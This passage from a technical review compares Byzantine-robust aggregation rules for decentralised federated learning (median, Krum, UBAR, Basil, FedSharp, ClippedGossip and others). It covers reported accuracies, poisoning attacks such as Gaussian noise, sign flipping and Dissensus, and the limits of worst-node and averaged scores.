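The failures at 0.5 are weak evidence of the other rules' quality, because the median, Krum and the trimmed mean need an honest majority, and Bulyan needs more than three quarters of the vectors to be honest. UBAR's setting of 0.4 suited this case because an honest node in that network has about 24 neighbours, half of them honest, and UBAR keeps only the nine or so closest.

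BRIDGE and the median may have failed together because they were nearly the same rule. For the rules taken from server-based training, Guo and colleagues set the assumed share of Byzantine neighbours to 0.6 or the maximum the rule allows, whichever was smaller. If they did the same for BRIDGE, it discarded almost half of the values as too high and almost half as too low, then averaged the few left in the middle.

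UBAR was much faster than Krum and Bulyan. In a 30-node network on CIFAR-10, it took 0.55 seconds per round to aggregate, compared with 0.26 for the median, 4.36 for Krum and 16.22 for Bulyan. The training step took about 0.05 seconds.

### The median also failed with no attacker

Guo and colleagues first ran every rule without Byzantine nodes. With 50 nodes at a connection ratio of 0.4, the decentralised median didn't converge on either dataset. With 30 nodes at a ratio of 0.6, both the median and BRIDGE failed to produce a correct model. Krum and BRIDGE converged badly on CIFAR-10, especially in larger networks. UBAR and Bulyan did slightly better than plain averaging and converged faster. Guo and colleagues argue that this is because averaging includes some poorly performing models even when every node is honest.

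The number of neighbours may affect the median more than the size of the network does. A node has about 20 neighbours in the 50-node network and about 17 in the 30-node network with a ratio of 0.6. The paper reports no failure of the median in the 40-node network with a ratio of 0.4, where a node has about 16 neighbours.

Adding Byzantine nodes in the attack tests gives honest nodes more neighbours. If the new nodes form links at the same rate, an honest node has about 13 neighbours when the Byzantine fraction is 0.1, 17 at 0.3 and 24 at 0.5. At 0.3 and 0.5, the number of neighbours is therefore in the range where the median had already failed without an attack. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra neighbours, an experimenter would have to add the same number of honest nodes instead and compare the results.

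Later experiments also found that the median can lower accuracy when there is no attack. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 20 nodes on MNIST, each with ten neighbours. A fifth of the nodes were malicious in the attack tests. The nodes in each digit's group received 80% of that digit's images. With no attack, worst-node accuracy was 90% under averaging and 86% under both the median and UBAR.

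Robust aggregation reduced accuracy much more when each node held only three digits. Without an attack, averaging still reached 90%, but UBAR fell to 58% and the median to 44%. Gaussian noise then reduced the median to 12%, so most of the gap between 90% and 12% existed before the attack. UBAR, which Guo and colleagues designed for IID data, fell another ten points to 48%.

### How a mean hides a ruined node

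These invented results for three networks of 30 honest nodes show how the minimum differs from the mean:

| Network | Accuracies | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All 30 nodes at 95% | 95.0% | 95% |
| B | 29 nodes at 98%, one at 10% | 95.1% | 10% |
| C | All 30 nodes at 10% | 10.0% | 10% |

The mean is slightly higher for B than for A, although one node in B has a useless model. If each node belongs to a different hospital, the hospital with that model gains nothing from the high accuracy of the other 29. The minimum shows the failure but doesn't distinguish B from C, where the attack has ruined every model. Guo and colleagues report that the median didn't converge with 50 nodes, but their curve doesn't show whether one node failed or all 50 did.

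Fang and colleagues scored a network by the highest test error among its honest nodes, and left out the average error because it can hide large errors at single nodes. They also considered *consensus error*, the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average. This error can be tiny when every model is equally bad. Under an attack designed for the trimmed mean, averaging had a consensus error of 0.01 but a worst-node accuracy of 9%.

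When each node trained alone, without exchanging models, the worst-node accuracy was 71%. A defence that scores below this leaves at least one node less accurate than the worst node was when training alone. Averaging under Gaussian noise scores 10%, far below this.

### Other scores that look similar

*Worst-attack accuracy* is the lowest accuracy a defence reaches across a set of attacks. Allouah and colleagues used it for models trained with a server. In a decentralised test, an experimenter can take the minimum over both nodes and attacks. The table shows Fang and colleagues' worst-node accuracies for MNIST, and its last column gives the lowest value across their seven main attacks. BALANCE, their proposed defence, accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own.

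| Rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | Worst of seven attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Krum | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 89% | 89% | 13% |
| Decentralised median | 86% | 85% | 34% |
| UBAR | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| BALANCE | 90% | 90% | 89% |

UBAR lost no accuracy under Gaussian noise but collapsed when Byzantine nodes replaced the pixels of their training images with noise and trained on those images. A high worst-node accuracy under one attack therefore does not show that a method will withstand another. The values in the last column depend on which attacks are tested, and adding more attacks can lower them but never raise them.

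Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, instead measured the accuracy of the average of all honest nodes' models. Their network had ten nodes, two of them Byzantine. The Byzantine nodes sent noise with σ = 30 in the Gaussian attack, and the negated average of a node's honest neighbours' models in the sign-flipping attack. Sign-flipping was the strongest attack on their CIFAR-10 network, where the trimmed mean and a clipping rule had low accuracy from the start.

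No node holds this averaged model, and the nodes couldn't compute it without knowing which of them were honest. Its accuracy can also stay high when one node has failed completely. Suppose seven of eight honest nodes hold the softmax regression model x and an attack has turned the eighth into −x. The average is (7x − x)/8 = 0.75x, which predicts the same classes as x, so its accuracy doesn't drop even though the eighth node ranks the classes in reverse.

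*On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025) found that averaging all the local models can produce a better model than any node has. A paper that reports the averaged model's accuracy may therefore show higher figures than one that reports the worst node's, even if both trained identical networks.

In their 100-node experiments, Peng and colleagues tested one honest node chosen at random. The expected score of such a test equals the mean over all honest nodes, but if one of 80 honest nodes is ruined, the test finds it only 1.25% of the time. Peng and colleagues also reported the variance of the honest models, which can reveal a node that has moved far from the rest.

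These distinctions disappear if all honest nodes hold the same model. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) achieves this with a protocol that makes the nodes agree on which updates to combine. The protocol requires more than two thirds of the nodes to be honest, and the number of messages each node handles grows with the square of the network's size. The experiments used up to 13 nodes.

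### When the minimum misleads

One badly placed node can determine the whole score. Peng and colleagues point out that an honest node whose neighbours are all Byzantine can do no better than train on its own images. A worst-node score would count that node's accuracy against the aggregation rule, although no rule could improve it. Guo and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that links between honest nodes connect all of them.

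Their assumption still allows an honest node to have more Byzantine neighbours than honest ones. With 30 honest nodes, 13 Byzantine ones and a 40% chance of each link, a given honest node has about a 1.5% chance of being in this position. Roughly a third of such networks contain at least one such node. Under the decentralised median, negated models would reduce that node's model to about zero, and the worst-node accuracy would fall to about 10% even if the other 29 honest nodes did well.

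The minimum also tends to fall as the network grows, even if no node becomes less reliable. The next table assumes that the nodes' results are independent. Its middle column gives the expected minimum if accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The last column gives the chance of at least one ruined node if each has a 1% chance of failing.

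| Honest nodes | Expected minimum | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 93.5% | 10% |
| 30 | 93.0% | 26% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 63% |

Ordinary variation lowers the worst honest node's accuracy by only one point when a network grows from 10 to 100 nodes, but rare failures have a much larger effect. The same rule could score 93% on 30 nodes and 10% on 100, even if each node is equally reliable in both tests. It is fairer to compare networks by the share of honest nodes that do worse than they would alone, because the expected share doesn't depend on the number of nodes.

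Proofs that cover every node face the same difficulty. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) requires the expected gradient to be small at each honest node's model, not just on average. In its method, each node requests models from a new random set of nodes every round, so no node stays surrounded by attackers. The proof needs a limit on how many Byzantine nodes any honest node draws in any round. If a fifth of the nodes are Byzantine, having ten times as many honest nodes adds about 35 requests to the number given by the paper's formula.

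Random choices in the experiment affect the minimum more than the mean, because a different network or placement of Byzantine nodes can ruin one node's accuracy and leave the rest unharmed. Guo and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Fang and colleagues averaged ten runs, which helps but can still mislead. If the worst node reaches 90% in nine runs and 10% in one, the average is 82%, the same as for a rule that reaches 82% every time. Publishing the minimum for each run would distinguish the two cases.

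The score also depends on when training stops. In the *FedSharp* tests, Basil's accuracy under the Gaussian attack rose at first and later fell, mainly because link noise accumulated. Stopping early would have made Basil look much better. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) reports its main accuracy comparison at round 30, which can't show how accuracy would have changed later.

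Worst-node accuracy is ambiguous when it is reported for the best round instead of the last, because the best round can be chosen for the whole network or for each node separately. Suppose one node scores 95% and then 70% over two rounds, while another scores 70% and then 95%. The worst-node accuracy is 70% in both rounds. Taking each node's best round before taking the minimum gives 95%, although the two nodes never reached 95% in the same round.

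## Keeping the models that do well on local data

UBAR checks a model's loss only after discarding the most distant neighbours. Basil (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) omits the distance check. Each node continues from whichever recent model has the lowest loss on the node's own images.

### A ring that passes models along

The nodes take turns around a ring in a random order, and each stores the latest model from each of its S predecessors. When its turn comes, a node does the following:

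1. It draws a random batch of its own images.
2. It computes the loss of all S stored models on that batch.
3. It takes the model with the lowest loss and improves it by one gradient step on the same batch.
4. It sends the result to the next S nodes.

If b nodes are Byzantine, storing S = b + 1 models guarantees that every node has at least one honest model, even if all the Byzantine nodes are consecutive. For 33 Byzantine nodes, that means storing 34 models. Because the order is random, far fewer usually suffice. With 100 nodes and S = 10, the chance that ten consecutive nodes are Byzantine is at most 0.05%. With S = 2, however, training failed in every trial. A larger S also makes a node more likely to pick an older model and lose the steps taken since, because a small batch measures loss imprecisely.

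The convergence proof relies on the nearest honest predecessor's model having the lowest expected loss, since that model has had the most gradient steps. Elkordy and colleagues derive this for a learning rate of at least 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, but the derivation reverses an inequality. Gradient steps reliably lower the loss only when they are small. At a learning rate of exactly 1/L, the formula guarantees a drop only while the true gradient is larger than the sampling error, a condition that fails late in training. The proof also assumes that every Byzantine model has a higher loss than the honest ones.

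### Basil against UBAR on CIFAR-10

The main tests used 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, with 500 IID CIFAR-10 images per node. In the Gaussian attack, Byzantine nodes sent pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. Basil's worst-node accuracy was about 16 points higher than UBAR's.

Part of that lead is unrelated to attacks, because Basil also converged much faster than UBAR when every node was honest. In one lap of Basil's ring, a model can collect 67 gradient steps in sequence, one from each of 67 honest nodes. When nodes train in parallel, each model gets one step per round and then mixes with its neighbours. UBAR needed five times as much computation and communication as Basil to reach 41% accuracy. The two methods took nearly the same time to reach that level, because only one node in Basil's ring works at any moment.

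The ring alone does not protect against attacks. Elkordy and colleagues also tested a plain ring, in which each node continues from its immediate predecessor's model. It did better than Basil when there was no attack, but converged poorly under every attack they tested.

They reported that the inverse-sign attack on whole models was weak even against the plain ring, but gave no reason. A likely one is that negating a model twice restores it, so the model in the ring keeps switching between x and −x. Honest nodes take gradient steps at both, and together these steps amount to gradient descent on

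loss(x) + loss(−x)

Softmax regression can't make both terms small, because changing the input from x to −x reverses the model's ranking of the classes. A network with hidden units can, because units that are inactive for x may be active for −x, so separate sets of units can learn the task for x and for −x.

Elkordy and colleagues therefore used a stronger version, in which a Byzantine node randomly chooses, for each layer, whether to negate that layer's parameters. Their network had five layers, so there were 32 possible sign patterns, too many for one set of parameters to work under all of them. Basil withstood this attack too.

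Basil's accuracy was less stable in larger rings. With 400 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine, its worst-node accuracy fluctuated strongly from round to round. Splitting the nodes into eight rings that trained in parallel and exchanged models made this accuracy more stable.

### Why loss misleads a node with one class

When each node held images of only one class, Basil and UBAR failed under Gaussian noise and under layer-by-layer negation. Elkordy and colleagues explain that a model may then have a high loss either because an attacker corrupted it or just because honest nodes trained it on other classes.

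A low loss is also ambiguous, because a network with large random weights often predicts the same class for nearly every image. On a balanced batch with ten classes, such a network is wrong nine times out of ten and has a very high loss. But on a node that holds only images of frogs, one that always predicts "frog" has a loss near zero, lower than any honest model's. If three of a node's ten stored models are noise and each predicts a single class at random, the chance that at least one predicts the node's own class is 27%. If one does, the node improves that model and passes it on.

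UBAR failed in this setting even without Byzantine nodes. A model fitted to one class does better on that class than almost any neighbour's model, so few neighbours pass the loss check and little information spreads.

Elkordy and colleagues propose that nodes share some of their images before training, without revealing who contributed which. When each node shared 5% of its images, Basil withstood both attacks again, while UBAR's accuracy stayed low. Each node then received 25 images from each of the other 99 nodes, or 2,475 in total, about five times as many as it started with. Sharing gives up part of the privacy that motivates distributed training. Elkordy and colleagues suggest sharing only non-sensitive images, such as photographs of landmarks, and present the scheme as protection against faults rather than malicious behaviour. Malicious nodes could contribute mislabelled images, and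 a third of the contributing nodes are Byzantine.

### Noise from honest links

*FedSharp*, from November 2026, repeats Basil's setting with 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, but adds noise to the links. Every time a node receives a model, each parameter changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The tests combined two attacks with IID and non-IID data. One attack was Gaussian noise, and the other, the hidden attack, was the honest average with a single parameter changed. These are the lowest and highest accuracies over the four combinations:

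| Images | Basil | FedSharp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 29.4–38.1% | 93.5–94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0–30.5% | 32.8–48.8% |

The Gaussian attack accounts for little of Basil's drop in accuracy. The attackers' noise is a hundred times larger than the link noise, so their models have a high loss and Basil rejects them. When the experimenters removed the Byzantine nodes but kept the link noise, Basil's accuracy decayed in much the same way.

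The damage comes from accumulation. Near a minimum with curvature h, one gradient step at learning rate η shrinks a parameter's error by a factor of 1 − ηh, and the next link adds fresh noise of variance σ². The two effects balance when the accumulated variance is about

σ² / (2ηh)

This is the noise of roughly the last 1/(2ηh) links. In the experiments, the learning rate fell from about 0.03 to 0.0019 over 500 rounds. With h = 1, the value *FedSharp* uses, a model carries the noise of about 17 links at the start and 267 at the end, and the standard deviation of that noise rises from 0.04 to 0.16 per parameter. In the MNIST network from the Basil tests, first-layer weights start between −0.036 and 0.036, so noise of this size can obscure much of what the model has learned. Lowering the learning rate, which normally helps a model settle, here weakens the only process that removes the noise.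 Choosing a different stored model doesn't help much, because all of them carry it.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. In FedSharp, each node stores models from 66 predecessors, at least 33 of them honest, and averages the 33 with the lowest loss. At best, this divides the noise variance by 33, reducing the final standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.03.

Averaging so many models could include some from attackers, so FedSharp first compares each model with the coordinate-wise median of all 66. It divides the largest difference in any parameter by the root-mean-square difference. This ratio is about 4.8 for noise spread over 90,000 parameters and about 300 when one parameter accounts for the whole difference. In the MNIST tests, FedSharp rejected models with a ratio above 11.9, and hidden attackers ended up with only about 2% of the weight in the average.

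The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging, because FedSharp nodes took five gradient steps per turn while Basil nodes took one, and extra steps also remove noise. FedSharp stored 66 models per node and Basil stored ten. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison didn't include an inverse-sign attack.

*FedSharp* reports "test accuracy" as its main score without explaining how it combines the nodes' results. It reports worst-node accuracy separately for the hidden attack on MNIST, where the worst honest node reached 94.7% on IID data and 93.3% on non-IID data, compared with main scores of 94.9% and 93.8%. It gives no worst-node figures for the Gaussian attack.

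### When half the nodes are malicious

A server with trusted images can also select models by loss. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), ten nodes trained on IID data and sent their models to such a server. The server computed each model's loss on the trusted images, split the losses into a low group and a high group, and averaged the models in the low group. The method didn't require knowing how many nodes were malicious.

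From round 15 of 50, five of the ten nodes attacked. In the Gaussian attack, they added noise with mean 0.25 and variance 1 to their updates. In the false-label attack, they relabelled class c as 9 − c. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the rounds after the attack began and over three runs:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, inverse sign | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, false labels | MNIST, false labels |
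| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-based clustering | 67.0% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 98.4% |
| Plain average | 67.3% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.4% | 2.3% | 14.2% | 33.2% | 41.3% |
| Krum | 60.3% | 59.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 48.7% |
| MultiKrum | 66.6% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 65.1% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum did as well as the clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues, or slightly better, under all three attacks. Clustering had a clear advantage only under false labels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Kritharakis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others.

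Large noise from six nodes out of 20 barely affects the median, but noise from five out of ten affects it more. The median of ten values is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth in sorted order. If the noise values fall on both sides of the honest ones, the fifth and sixth are both honest. If all five fall on the same side, the median is halfway between a noise value and an honest one. When the noise has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, this happens to about 9% of the parameters in every round, and mostly shifts the median upward.

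### How accuracy falls below chance

A model that scores 2% where guessing scores 10% must be using information in the images to avoid the right answer. Gradient ascent on the loss produces such a model, because each step lowers the probability of the correct class.

Kritharakis and colleagues describe the attack as reversing the sign of every entry of the gradient. If the malicious nodes had trained normally and then negated the change in their models, the five honest and five reversed changes would have roughly cancelled, and accuracy would have stayed near its level before the attack. If they had negated their whole models, the average would have been near zero and accuracy near 10%. A score of 2% fits better with nodes that reversed the gradient at each step of their local training. Near a minimum, honest steps are small or conflict with one another, whereas uphill steps reinforce one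 another, so the honest steps don't cancel them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, averaging and the median ended at about 10% under the same attack, as they would if the model gave every image the same label.

False labels can reduce accuracy even further. In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), eight of ten nodes relabeled digit c as 9 − c on moderately uneven data, and accuracy on MNIST with median aggregation fell to 0.8%. A model that learned the false labels perfectly would score zero, because no digit equals nine minus itself.

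### Why Krum survives some attacks at one half

Krum's guarantee holds only if the number of Byzantine nodes, b, is at most three out of ten. The experimenters set b to 5 anyway, so Krum scored each model by its distance to its three nearest neighbours. Every honest model has four honest peers, so those three neighbours can all be honest. Models with independent noise lie far from all other models, including one another, so an honest model has the lowest score.

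Exact negation would have been harder to detect, because negating five models, or the changes in them, does not change the distances among them. The false group would be as compact as the honest one, and Krum would often return a false model. Krum's accuracy of 59.2% under the inverse-sign attack therefore also suggests that the malicious nodes trained to increase the loss, which scattered their models.

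With false labels, the honest and false models each form a compact group. Krum scored 48.7% on MNIST and 43.2% on Fashion-MNIST, about half of the 97.6% and 86.2% it scored without an attack. It apparently returned an honest model in half the rounds and a false one in the rest. If it had chosen at random, the MNIST runs would have differed by about eight points, but the reported spread is 0.07, so Krum probably switched between the groups in a nearly regular pattern.

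### Why updates alone can't settle it

Suppose half the nodes train on correctly labelled digits and the other half label every digit c as 9 − c. Both groups follow the same procedure and produce consistent models. If the second labelling were the true one, the server would receive exactly the same messages. An aggregation rule that uses only those messages must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

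*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a short impossibility proof with a single parameter. Half the nodes hold data whose correct answer is −1, and the other half hold data whose correct answer is +1. Suppose a method guarantees a squared error of at most 1/4, with a failure probability of at most 1/3, whichever half is honest. Then with probability at least 1/3, its output is within 0.5 of both −1 and +1. No number is that close to both, so no such method exists.

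The proof rules out a guarantee against every attack, but a method can still withstand a particular one. Krum can withstand noise from half the nodes because the noisy models don't resemble a second honest group. With non-IID data, training can fail when well under half the nodes are Byzantine. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) describes tests with ten honest nodes, each holding a different MNIST digit, and between one and nine Byzantine nodes using the inverse-sign attack. Even with nearest-neighbour mixing, training broke down before the Byzantine fraction reached a quarter.

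### What trusted data adds

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers datasets in which half or more of the points may be false. A learner can then return several candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth, and use a small amount of trusted data to choose among them. In the example with two labellings, a single trusted image would nearly always be enough to identify the right model. Subtle damage takes more data to detect, so distinguishing a model with 98% accuracy from one with 97.5% would take a few thousand trusted images.

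*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that the number of trusted points can be far smaller than the number of parameters. But the final answer can't be more accurate than the best candidate, and earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates.

Kritharakis and colleagues give a simple argument for selecting by loss. If the loss on the trusted images is always within δ of the true loss, the model with the lowest trusted loss has a true loss at most 2δ above the honest models' average, whoever sent it. An attacker's model can therefore be selected only if it works about as well as an honest one. The argument does not cover backdoors, which leave the loss on ordinary images almost unchanged.

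It also covers only a server that keeps one model, but the proposed method averages a group of models. Colluding nodes could exploit the grouping. Suppose five honest models have losses near 1, four false models have losses of 5, and one false model has a loss of 1,000. Splitting the losses into two clusters separates the model at 1,000 from the other nine, so the other four false models enter the average. The experiments assumed that malicious nodes act independently.

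FedGreed chooses which models to average by testing the average itself. The server sorts the models by their loss on trusted data, starts with the best one and adds the next as long as doing so lowers the loss of the running average. On moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet split with a = 1), FedGreed kept 96.9% accuracy on MNIST when eight of ten nodes added noise, while median aggregation fell to 9.8%.

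On very uneven data (a = 0.1), however, three noisy nodes out of ten reduced FedGreed's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 51% to 10%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to 19%, while MultiKrum, which uses no trusted data, kept 80%. The trusted images covered all classes, but each honest node had trained mainly on a few, so honest models also had high losses. Ranking by loss can therefore place an honest model below one that guesses uniformly. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that image, while one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

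The server also needs a source of trusted images. In the clustering experiment on CIFAR-10, it had 5,000 of them, as many as each node, taken from the official test set. It had to run ten models on all of these images in every round. A server could train a classifier by itself with that many images, but the paper doesn't report how well that would have worked.

A server can also use trusted data to check the direction of updates instead of their loss. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, compared each node's gradient with one computed on trusted data and gave more weight to those that agreed with it. According to their error bound, a smaller share of honest nodes slows training but doesn't increase the final error, which grows with the mismatch between the trusted data and the honest nodes' data. Some mismatch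 is tolerable in practice. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) found large gains in accuracy with many malicious nodes even when the server's dataset was small and differed from the nodes' combined data.

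## Where the Byzantine nodes sit in the network

Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on networks with random links, in which few honest nodes depended on one particular neighbour. But many real networks have bottlenecks, such as a single undersea cable between two densely connected continents. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, studied an extreme case called the dumbbell, in which a single link joins two fully connected groups of ten nodes.

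### Two groups that never agree

He and colleagues first trained on CIFAR-10 with IID data and no attacker. They then tested the average of the models within each group and the average of all 20 models. With the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each group's average scored over 80%, but the average of all 20 scored under 30%.

Neural networks can reach the same accuracy with very different parameters, and averaging the parameters of two good models often produces a bad one. The low score therefore means that the groups had converged to different models. Worst-node accuracy would probably not have shown this, because both groups had learned the task.

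The split does more harm when the groups hold different images. In an MNIST test, one group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median and UBAR, the first group's average accuracy reached only 50%, about what a model scores if it can classify only half the digits.

The failure comes from how the two nodes at the ends of the shared link combine models. Each combines 11 models: its own, nine from its group and one from the other group. Once the difference between the groups exceeds the differences within them, the outside model has the highest or lowest value for nearly every parameter, so a trimmed mean that discards even one value at each end removes it. The geometric median fails in a similar way. If the ten models from a group are identical, the median equals that shared model however far away the eleventh is. UBAR's loss check probably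 rejects the outside model too, as it rejected most neighbours' models when each node held a single class.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. Bucketing with pairs of models lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, but it raised the geometric median by only one point and hardly changed UBAR. Adding a second link between the groups left all three rules at 50%. Using both remedies together brought all three above 50%.

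### Clipping the differences

ClippedGossip, the method He and colleagues propose, limits the influence of a distant model without discarding it. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It subtracts its own model from each neighbour's model.
2. It shortens every difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, without changing its direction.
3. It multiplies each difference by the weight of that link and adds the results to its own model.

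In the dumbbell, the shared link has a weight of 1/11. If the models at its two ends are 10 units apart and τ is 1, the model at one end moves the node at the other by 1/11 of a unit per round. A Byzantine node with a link of the same weight could not move that node any further, whatever it sent. If both honest nodes use the same τ, they move towards each other by equal amounts, so clipping doesn't shift the average of the honest models.

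On the dumbbell network without attackers, ClippedGossip matched plain averaging on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the average of all 20 models did at least as well as the group averages, for both IID and non-IID data.

The proof uses a radius τ that depends on which neighbours are honest, which a node can't know. But in the experiments, fixed values between 0.1 and 10 gave similar results. An adaptive rule from He and colleagues sets τ from the distances to the nearest neighbours, leaving out the farthest ones up to the assumed Byzantine weight.

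The adaptive rule can again block information at the bottleneck. If a node at the end of the shared link allows for one Byzantine neighbour, the rule leaves out the outside model when it sets the radius, which then depends only on distances within the group. These distances shrink as the group's models become more alike, so the outside model has less and less effect.

In the convergence theorem, a bottleneck in the network raises the bound on the error that remains after training. The bound is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the spectral gap, which is 1 when every honest node has a link to every other and 0 when the honest nodes fall into separate parts. For the dumbbell, γ is 0.0154, which makes the bound about 4,200 times larger than for a fully linked network. A second link raises γ to 0.0286 and reduces that factor to about 1,200. He et al. therefore recommend both clipping and adding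 random links.

No aggregation rule can reliably estimate the honest average in every network. Suppose two fully connected groups of 100 nodes share one link, and a single Byzantine node has one link to each group, giving it just two of the network's 9,903 links. Every node in group A holds the value 0. The Byzantine node can imitate a third group, so A appears to have two neighbouring groups, one holding 0 and the other holding 1. The honest average is 0 if group B holds 0, and 0.5 if B holds 1. The messages that reach A can be identical in both cases, so any answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

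### How Dissensus keeps nodes apart

He and colleagues also designed an attack for networks without a server. Dissensus aims to stop honest nodes from agreeing, and it sends each of them a different false model. For a node with model xᵢ, every Byzantine neighbour sends

xᵢ − ε × (weighted sum of xₖ − xᵢ over the honest neighbours k) ÷ (total weight of the Byzantine neighbours)

The positive number ε sets the strength of the attack. For example, suppose a node holds the value 4 for one parameter and its three honest neighbours hold 6, 7 and 8. All models, including the node's own, have equal weight. The neighbours' differences from the node's value are 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. With ε = 1, a single Byzantine neighbour sends 4 − 9 = −5. The average of all five values is then 4, so averaging leaves the node's value unchanged. With ε = 1.5, the Byzantine neighbour sends 4 − 1.5 × 9 = −9.5.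 The average is then 3.1, so the node moves away from its honest neighbours.

Dissensus is an inverse-sign attack on the differences between models, rather than on gradients or whole models. A distance check can catch a negated model, but under Dissensus the false model is close to the node's own model whenever the honest neighbours' models are. The attacker must know the honest models to compute the false one. In a network with a central server, the false contributions would add up to zero and the attack would have no effect.

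Clipping reduces this attack's effect but doesn't remove it. On a dumbbell network with 11 honest nodes and up to three Byzantine ones, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell as the Byzantine nodes' weight increased. At the highest weights, the average of all honest models did worse than the averages within each group. The same happened with the trimmed mean when there was no attacker.

Another test shows that the fraction of Byzantine nodes in the whole network can matter little. Five honest nodes formed a ring, and each also had two Byzantine neighbours. Two thirds of the 15 nodes were therefore Byzantine, but each honest node combined three honest models, including its own, with only two false ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median withstood some of the attacks, but adding one more Byzantine neighbour to a single honest node ruined training for the whole ring under both rules. ClippedGossip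 withstood the attacks even then, partly because a node always starts from its own model. The data were also IID, so each node could have learned the task alone.

### How much Byzantine weight a network can tolerate

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found a limit that depends on two numbers:

- The *Byzantine weight* b is the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node. If every link has weight 1, it is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours.
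- The *algebraic connectivity* μ measures how well links hold the honest nodes together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link.

The connectivity is zero if the honest nodes are split into groups with no links between them, and it equals the number of honest nodes if every honest node is linked to every other.

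They call a method robust on a network if it always brings the honest models closer, on average, to their initial average. A guarantee based only on b and μ is possible only if

2b < μ

In a fully connected network, fewer than a third of the nodes can be Byzantine. Many aggregation rules that use a central server tolerate just under half. The limit is lower without a server because Byzantine nodes can send different models to different neighbours.

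Tolerating even one Byzantine neighbour per node would require a connectivity above 2, but the dumbbell network's connectivity is about 0.17.

The proof uses three groups of nodes, and the attacker controls one of them. In an example with four nodes per group, every node links to the other three in its group and to two nodes in each of the other groups. The first honest group holds the value 0 and the second holds 1. The Byzantine group sends 0 to the first honest group and 1 to the second.

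The first group then receives 0 from one neighbouring group and 1 from the other, and can't tell which is honest. If the group sending 0 were honest, all honest nodes would already agree, and any change would increase their error. A robust method must therefore leave the first group at 0. By the same argument, it must leave the second group at 1, so the two groups never move closer together. Here b is 2 and μ is 4, exactly at the limit.

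Adding honest neighbours doesn't help if they all belong to the node's own group. If each group has 100 nodes and each node still has two links to each of the other groups, an honest node has 101 honest neighbours and only two Byzantine ones. The connectivity is still 4, and the same argument applies. A node with over 98% honest neighbours can be in a network where no method is robust.

By the theorem, when 2b ≥ μ, every method fails on at least one network with those values of b and μ. A method may still work on other networks with the same values, and a guarantee that also used other features of a network might cover more cases.

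Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical clipping rule, CS₊. When all links have weight 1, a node finds its 2b most distant neighbours and shortens its difference from each to the smallest of those 2b differences. The proof requires 4b < μ, twice the connectivity that the limit requires. In a fully linked network, CS₊ tolerates Byzantine nodes if they make up less than a fifth of all nodes. Like the adaptive version of ClippedGossip, it can block information from passing through a bottleneck. If b is 1, a node at the end of the dumbbell's shared link shortens its difference from the node across the link to its distance from the farthest member of its own group.

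The MNIST tests used two groups of 13 honest nodes, with each node linked to eight nodes in the other group. The connectivity was 16, so the theoretical limit is eight Byzantine neighbours, while the proof for CS₊ covers at most three. The tests included up to 11 Byzantine neighbours.

They also introduced Spectral Heterogeneity, a stronger relative of Dissensus. Dissensus tries to increase disagreement in the next round, but honest nodes exchange models many times. Spectral Heterogeneity therefore pushes apart the two parts of the network with the weakest connection between them, because that disagreement takes the longest to disappear. It did more damage than Dissensus or *A Little Is Enough* to ClippedGossip and to two rules that discard distant models, but CS₊ held up well. Each training result comes from a single run, and the networks had many more links between groups than the dumbbell.

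### Drawing new neighbours every round

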